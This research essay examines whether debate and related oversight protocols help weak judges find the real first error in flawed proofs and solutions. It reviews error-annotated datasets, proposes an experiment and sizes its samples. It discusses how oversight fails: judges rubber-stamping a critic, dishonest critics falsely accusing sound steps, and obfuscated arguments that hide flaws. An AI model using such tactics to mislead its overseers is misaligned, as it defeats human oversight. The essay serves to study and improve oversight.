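In an invented example, a judge working alone reads 100 flawed solutions, rejects 60 and names the real error in 45. After debates about them, the judge rejects 80 and names the real error in 47. The judge has found only two more errors, while rejections for a wrong reason, or for no clear reason, have risen from 15 to 33. Most studies would report the 20-point rise in accuracy as a large benefit.

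The false objections behind those 33 rejections might persuade the judge to reject sound solutions too. The rejections also give little reason to expect debate to help with harder arguments, since the judge may just be trusting the critic.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) includes a flawed proof of a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem. The proof shows that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative, and later concludes from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A judge who rejected the proof only because they disliked the notation would get the same credit as one who noticed this specific error.

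Grading against an answer key can also miss weak reasoning when the final answer is right. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pilot debates on mathematics, the proposer had to find the largest possible value of a ratio. The proposer assumed without proof that a sequence falling in equal steps would give the maximum, and the critic accepted this. Because the final number matched the key, the critic's approval counted as correct.

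Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suspect that judges in the main experiment of *When does debate help a weak judge?* were mostly "rubber stamping" the critic, although an AI review of the transcripts suggested that the successful judges usually did some checking. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The critic probably made its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain part of the drop. Asking each judge to name the error would help show whether judges were checking or rubber stamping.

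### FindTheFlaws

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long solutions and arguments in which experts have marked the errors. The dataset sizes below leave out items that the researchers considered unreliable, for example because the experts disagreed about the right answer.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the errors | What the experts recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
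| Adversarial MedQA (medical exams) | 222 solutions | GPT-4's own mistakes | What was wrong with the reasoning |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (graduate-level science) | 382 solutions | Deceptive solutions drafted by GPT-4, mostly revised by experts | The first wrong step |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science and finance) | 190 solutions | Changes GPT-4 made to correct solutions | The wrong step and why it is wrong |
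| Python650 (programming) | 1,266 arguments about 633 programs | GPT-4's arguments for and against each program | Quotations of the faulty passages, with comments |
| CELS (law, surgery and the language Lojban) | 372 arguments with 4,022 sentences | GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's arguments for both answers to a question | Whether each sentence was flawed, and why |

This work was slow, with clinicians spending a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. The science experts tried to write errors that would fool a non-expert with internet access, and changed 165 of GPT-4's 198 drafts.

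On most of these datasets, a model says whether a solution is correct and describes any error. A version of Claude then decides whether that description matches the expert's.

An earlier and longer version of *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports the results in enough detail to compare the two tasks. The table shows how five models did on the science questions.

| Model | Flawed solutions rejected | Right error named | Sound solutions rejected |
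|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.8% | 53.4% | 62.3% |
| o3-mini | 95.8% | 61.8% | 44.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1% | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-4o | 74.9% | 41.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.1% | 31.4% | 45.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first at rejecting flawed solutions but came third at naming the errors. It also rejected most of the sound solutions, so its rejections were weak evidence of understanding. Using only flawed solutions and recording only verdicts would have hidden both problems.

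The 2026 version added stronger models, including o3. The table shows the best result on each dataset. F1 measures how well the model recognised correct solutions, and the last column shows how often the comparison identified the marked error.

| Dataset | Best F1 | Best at naming the error | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | 0.94 | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | 0.80 | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, shown the correct solution too) |
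| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, shown the correct solution too) |
| Python650 arguments | 0.97 | 76.8% | 59.6% (programmers) |
| Python650, right verdict for the wrong reason | – | 40.1% | 26.4% (programmers) |
| CELS Law | 0.90 | 81.9% | 58.7% (one lawyer) |
| CELS Lojban | 0.90 | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| CELS Surgery | 0.94 | 81.9% | 84.6% (vote of three clinicians) |

The Python650 subset most relevant to debate contains arguments that pair a correct verdict on whether a program works with a faulty explanation, such as one that places the bug in the wrong line. When GPT-4 argued for the correct verdict, programmers found problems in 323 of its 648 arguments. A critic in a debate could also be right by luck, and a judge who trusted it would still be scored as correct.

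Models were much worse at naming these flaws than at naming flaws in arguments with a wrong conclusion. But human programmers' explanations matched the recorded one only 26% of the time, so some of the difficulty probably comes from disagreement about what the flaw was.

### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed here combines existing parts. It would compare oversight protocols by whether they help a judge find the first error in a long solution. Each problem would have a sound solution and a flawed one whose first error is at a known step.

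| Condition | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Solution alone | The problem and the numbered solution |
| Consultancy | The problem, the solution and a model's defence of it |
| One critique | The problem, the solution and one statement from a critic, who may endorse or dispute it |
| Full debate | The problem, the solution, the critic's statement and two rounds of replies |
| Decomposition | One part of the solution at a time, with its premises and conclusion |

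A test needs a condition in which the judge sees the solution alone, because comparing debate only with consultancy can exaggerate its benefit. When Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems to their experiment, their larger Qwen judge had a macro-F1 of 0.535 after consultancy, 0.641 with the solution alone and 0.690 after debate. Debate's gain over consultancy was therefore about three times its gain over the solution alone. For the gpt-oss judge, debate beat consultancy by 6 points but did no better than the solution alone.

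Barkallah and colleagues supply a method for the decomposition condition. A model rewrites a proof as separate modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and reasoning. The checker examines one module at a time, assuming the results that module relies on are correct. The modules stayed about the same size however long the original proof was. But a rewrite can accidentally fix an error or add one, so researchers running the test would need to check that each planted error survived.

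The judge should be much worse than the debaters at finding errors. In the 2025 tests, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 76% of the wrong medical solutions and named the error in only 5%, while the best model in the 2026 version named the error in 80%. With a difference that large, a protocol could substantially improve the judge's performance.

Solutions with many steps usually belong to hard problems, so it is difficult to tell whether length or difficulty causes a judge to fail. When Barkallah and colleagues combined eight runs, decomposition found about as many errors as ordinary judging in competition proofs, but more in research papers. The papers were longer and harder, so either difference could explain the result.

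To separate the two, researchers could first test the judge on single steps and keep those that it judges correctly about 98% of the time. They could then combine these into solutions of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it will accept every step of a sound 10-step solution 82% of the time, but every step of a sound 40-step solution only 45% of the time.

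Debate should raise fewer false alarms than decomposition on long solutions, because the judge checks only the disputed steps. In decomposition the judge checks every step, so false alarms should build up as solutions get longer. If false alarms rose just as quickly with length in debate, narrowing the dispute would not be helping.

The experiment would record the verdict, the first error the judge names, false alarms on sound solutions, and the judge's time. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a suitable instruction for graders to read from the beginning, stop at the first wrong step, quote it and explain the problem. Time matters because a judge who spends ten minutes reading a debate might have found the error by spending those ten minutes on the solution instead.

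A judge could name the flawed step without following the reasoning, by repeating the critic. To test for this, researchers could replace some critiques with ones that attack a sound step and see whether the judge repeats the false objection. They could also ask the judge for something the critic didn't provide, such as a counterexample.

A separate arm would test obfuscated arguments, which contain flaws the debaters can't locate. Researchers could plant an error in each solution, tell the critic the correct final answer, and keep only the solutions in which the critic fails to find the error in, say, 20 attempts. The critic would then know that the solution was wrong but not where. The researchers would know where the error was, which they did not in the physics debates of 2020.

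Each flawed solution needs a sound counterpart of the same length, and a dishonest critic must claim that the sound one contains an error somewhere. If judges reject sound and flawed solutions equally often, debate has not helped them tell a hidden flaw from a false accusation.

Existing datasets contain few flaws suitable for testing oversight protocols. o3 failed to name the marked error in about 41 of the 191 flawed science solutions, even with the correct solution for comparison. Some of those failures may be disagreements about where the error was.

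### How many solutions would it need?

Suppose judges name the right error in 60% of flawed solutions without a protocol and in 70% with it. In an unpaired design, each condition has its own set of solutions. The number needed per condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Five conditions would need about 1,765 flawed solutions, plus sound ones to measure false alarms.

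No dataset in *FindTheFlaws* is large enough for two conditions. Modified TheoremQA has 95 flawed solutions, Adversarial MedQA has 160 and GPQA Diamond Plus has 191, which together would be enough for only one condition. Python650 has 633 flawed arguments with recorded explanations, too few for two conditions. CELS has thousands of marked sentences, but they come from only 372 arguments, and sentences from the same argument are not independent.

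A paired design, in which judges assess the same solutions under every condition, needs far fewer flawed solutions. About 155 would be enough if the judge found the error only with debate in 15% of them and only without debate in 5%. GPQA Diamond Plus could supply that many. A model judge can start afresh each time, but a person would remember the solution, so different people would have to judge it under each condition, and differences between them would add noise.

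Even a paired design gives imprecise results with a small dataset. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on only 120 grid puzzles, and the 95% confidence interval for its benefit with the Gemini models ran from 6 to 23 points.

Testing whether debate's benefit depends on solution length would take even more solutions. An unpaired design would need about 700 solutions in each of four groups to detect a 10-point difference in benefit between short and long solutions.

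### Have current models already solved these datasets?

By 2025, models matched or beat the human comparison on most of *FindTheFlaws*. Lojban was the main exception in the first version, but o3 had caught up there by the second version. Newer datasets of mathematical proofs are harder. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from spring 2026 on 350 olympiad-style proofs and 200 university-level ones. GPT-4o wrote the proofs, and experts marked the first wrong step in each flawed one.

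| Model | Olympiad, verdict | Olympiad, first error | University, verdict | University, first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3% | 72.3% | 87.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.1% | 71.7% | 77.0% | 64.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0% | 53.7% | 76.5% | 61.0% |

To be marked correct on finding the first error, a model had to name the marked step in a flawed proof or accept a sound one. The strongest models had not solved this task, and a small model such as Qwen3.5-9B was weak enough to serve as a judge. Newer models probably do better.

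*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 200 solutions that leading models had written for recent competition problems. GPT-5 averaged 90% across sound and flawed solutions when judging whether a solution was correct, and 71% when it also had to find the first error. The much smaller gpt-oss-20B scored 84% and 46%. By May 2026, Barkallah and colleagues could find about 90% of the wrong steps in this dataset by running GPT-5.4 mini eight times and counting a step as wrong if any run flagged it, though combining runs this way also produces more false alarms.

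Research-level proofs may remain useful as tests for longer. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs, but it could still accept unfamiliar false mathematics when the proof looked rigorous. Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors later corrected. These papers can't be used to measure the true rate of false alarms, because they may contain errors nobody has noticed.

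A protocol can still help a weak judge on a dataset that strong models have solved, but the results would be little evidence of whether it helps on problems where the debaters also make mistakes.

### Wrong labels and ambiguous errors

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky and colleagues dropped BigCodeBench, APPS and Omni-MATH because too many labels were wrong. They also dropped ZebraLogic, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ and the original ARC-AGI puzzles because they found that their models could already solve them, apart from questions with wrong labels. They kept IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad questions, only after correcting its labels.

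In an audit of BigCodeBench, AI reviewers flagged faults in 646 of its 1,140 programming tasks, or 57%. One task asked for a value for every day between two dates, including both dates, but its test required nine values for January 1 to January 10 instead of ten. Another test required three files with the same name in one folder, which file systems don't allow. Such faults distort debate in particular, because a critic can truthfully predict that a correct program will fail its test.

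Planting errors makes the labels more reliable, since the researchers know what they changed. But planted errors may differ from natural ones. Altering one line of a finished proof may leave later steps that no longer fit, giving the judge a clue that a natural mistake would not. Pandit and colleagues avoided this by using only errors that models had made, and people spent more than 500 hours marking the 200 solutions. At that rate, 350 solutions would take almost 900 hours. Researchers could save time by using planted errors for the main comparison, then checking whether the protocols rank in the same order on a smaller set of natural errors.

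Experts can also describe one error in several valid ways. In the olympiad proof, one expert might mark the line that misstates the earlier result, while another marks the line that relies on the misstatement. CELS reviewers agreed on 80–84% of sentences, depending on the subject. A fair scoring rule could accept any step that at least one qualified expert marked. People would also need to check a sample of the grading model's decisions, because the model may favour certain ways of describing an error.

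### Judges who solve the problem themselves

A judge may ignore the argument, solve the problem itself, and reject any solution with a different answer. Its verdicts can then be very accurate, but only on problems it can solve. Researchers can detect this by asking the judge to solve each problem first, then examining its verdicts separately on the problems it got wrong. Sudhir and colleagues made it a little harder for the judge to solve problems independently by giving a calculator to the debaters but not the judge.

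Problems that ask for a proof help too, because they have no final answer to compare. Tests could also use flawed solutions that still reach the right answer, so that the judge has to examine the steps. Such solutions are rare in existing data. Only 4 of the 95 flawed solutions in Modified TheoremQA reach the right answer.

### Could formal proofs supply the labels?

The proof-checking language Lean could provide labels without expert judgment. Researchers could translate a finished Lean proof into ordinary language to get a sound solution. They could then change one step and use Lean to prove that the new step is false.

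Wang and colleagues identify two difficulties with using Lean to check ordinary proofs. Suppose a proof derives B from A and then C from B. Lean might prove C from A in a different way, which would show that the conclusion is right but not that either step is valid. Lean also checks only the formal statement it receives, so if a model drops an assumption or reverses an implication while translating a step, Lean may confirm a statement that isn't in the proof.

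Their system splits a proof into small steps and uses Lean's results only when another check finds that the translation is faithful. With GPT-5.4, it raised first-error accuracy on the olympiad proofs from 72.3% to 81.4%. When the researchers relaxed the translation check, accuracy fell to 70.9%, slightly below GPT-5.4 without Lean. A failed proof attempt is not evidence of an error, because Lean may have run out of time.

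Starting from a finished Lean proof would avoid some of these problems, but someone would still have to check that the ordinary-language version matched it. The method would also work best in areas of mathematics that Lean's library covers well. Barkallah and colleagues note that formalising research mathematics can take months or years, even with AI assistance.

Lean cannot check an economic argument, but economists could build a test from the report on quantitative easing by planting an error in a section they agreed was sound. For example, they could change the date of a central bank speech so that it came after a fall in mortgage rates instead of before it, and leave the conclusion unchanged. They would know where the error was, but agreeing that the rest of the section was sound would probably be harder than for a proof.
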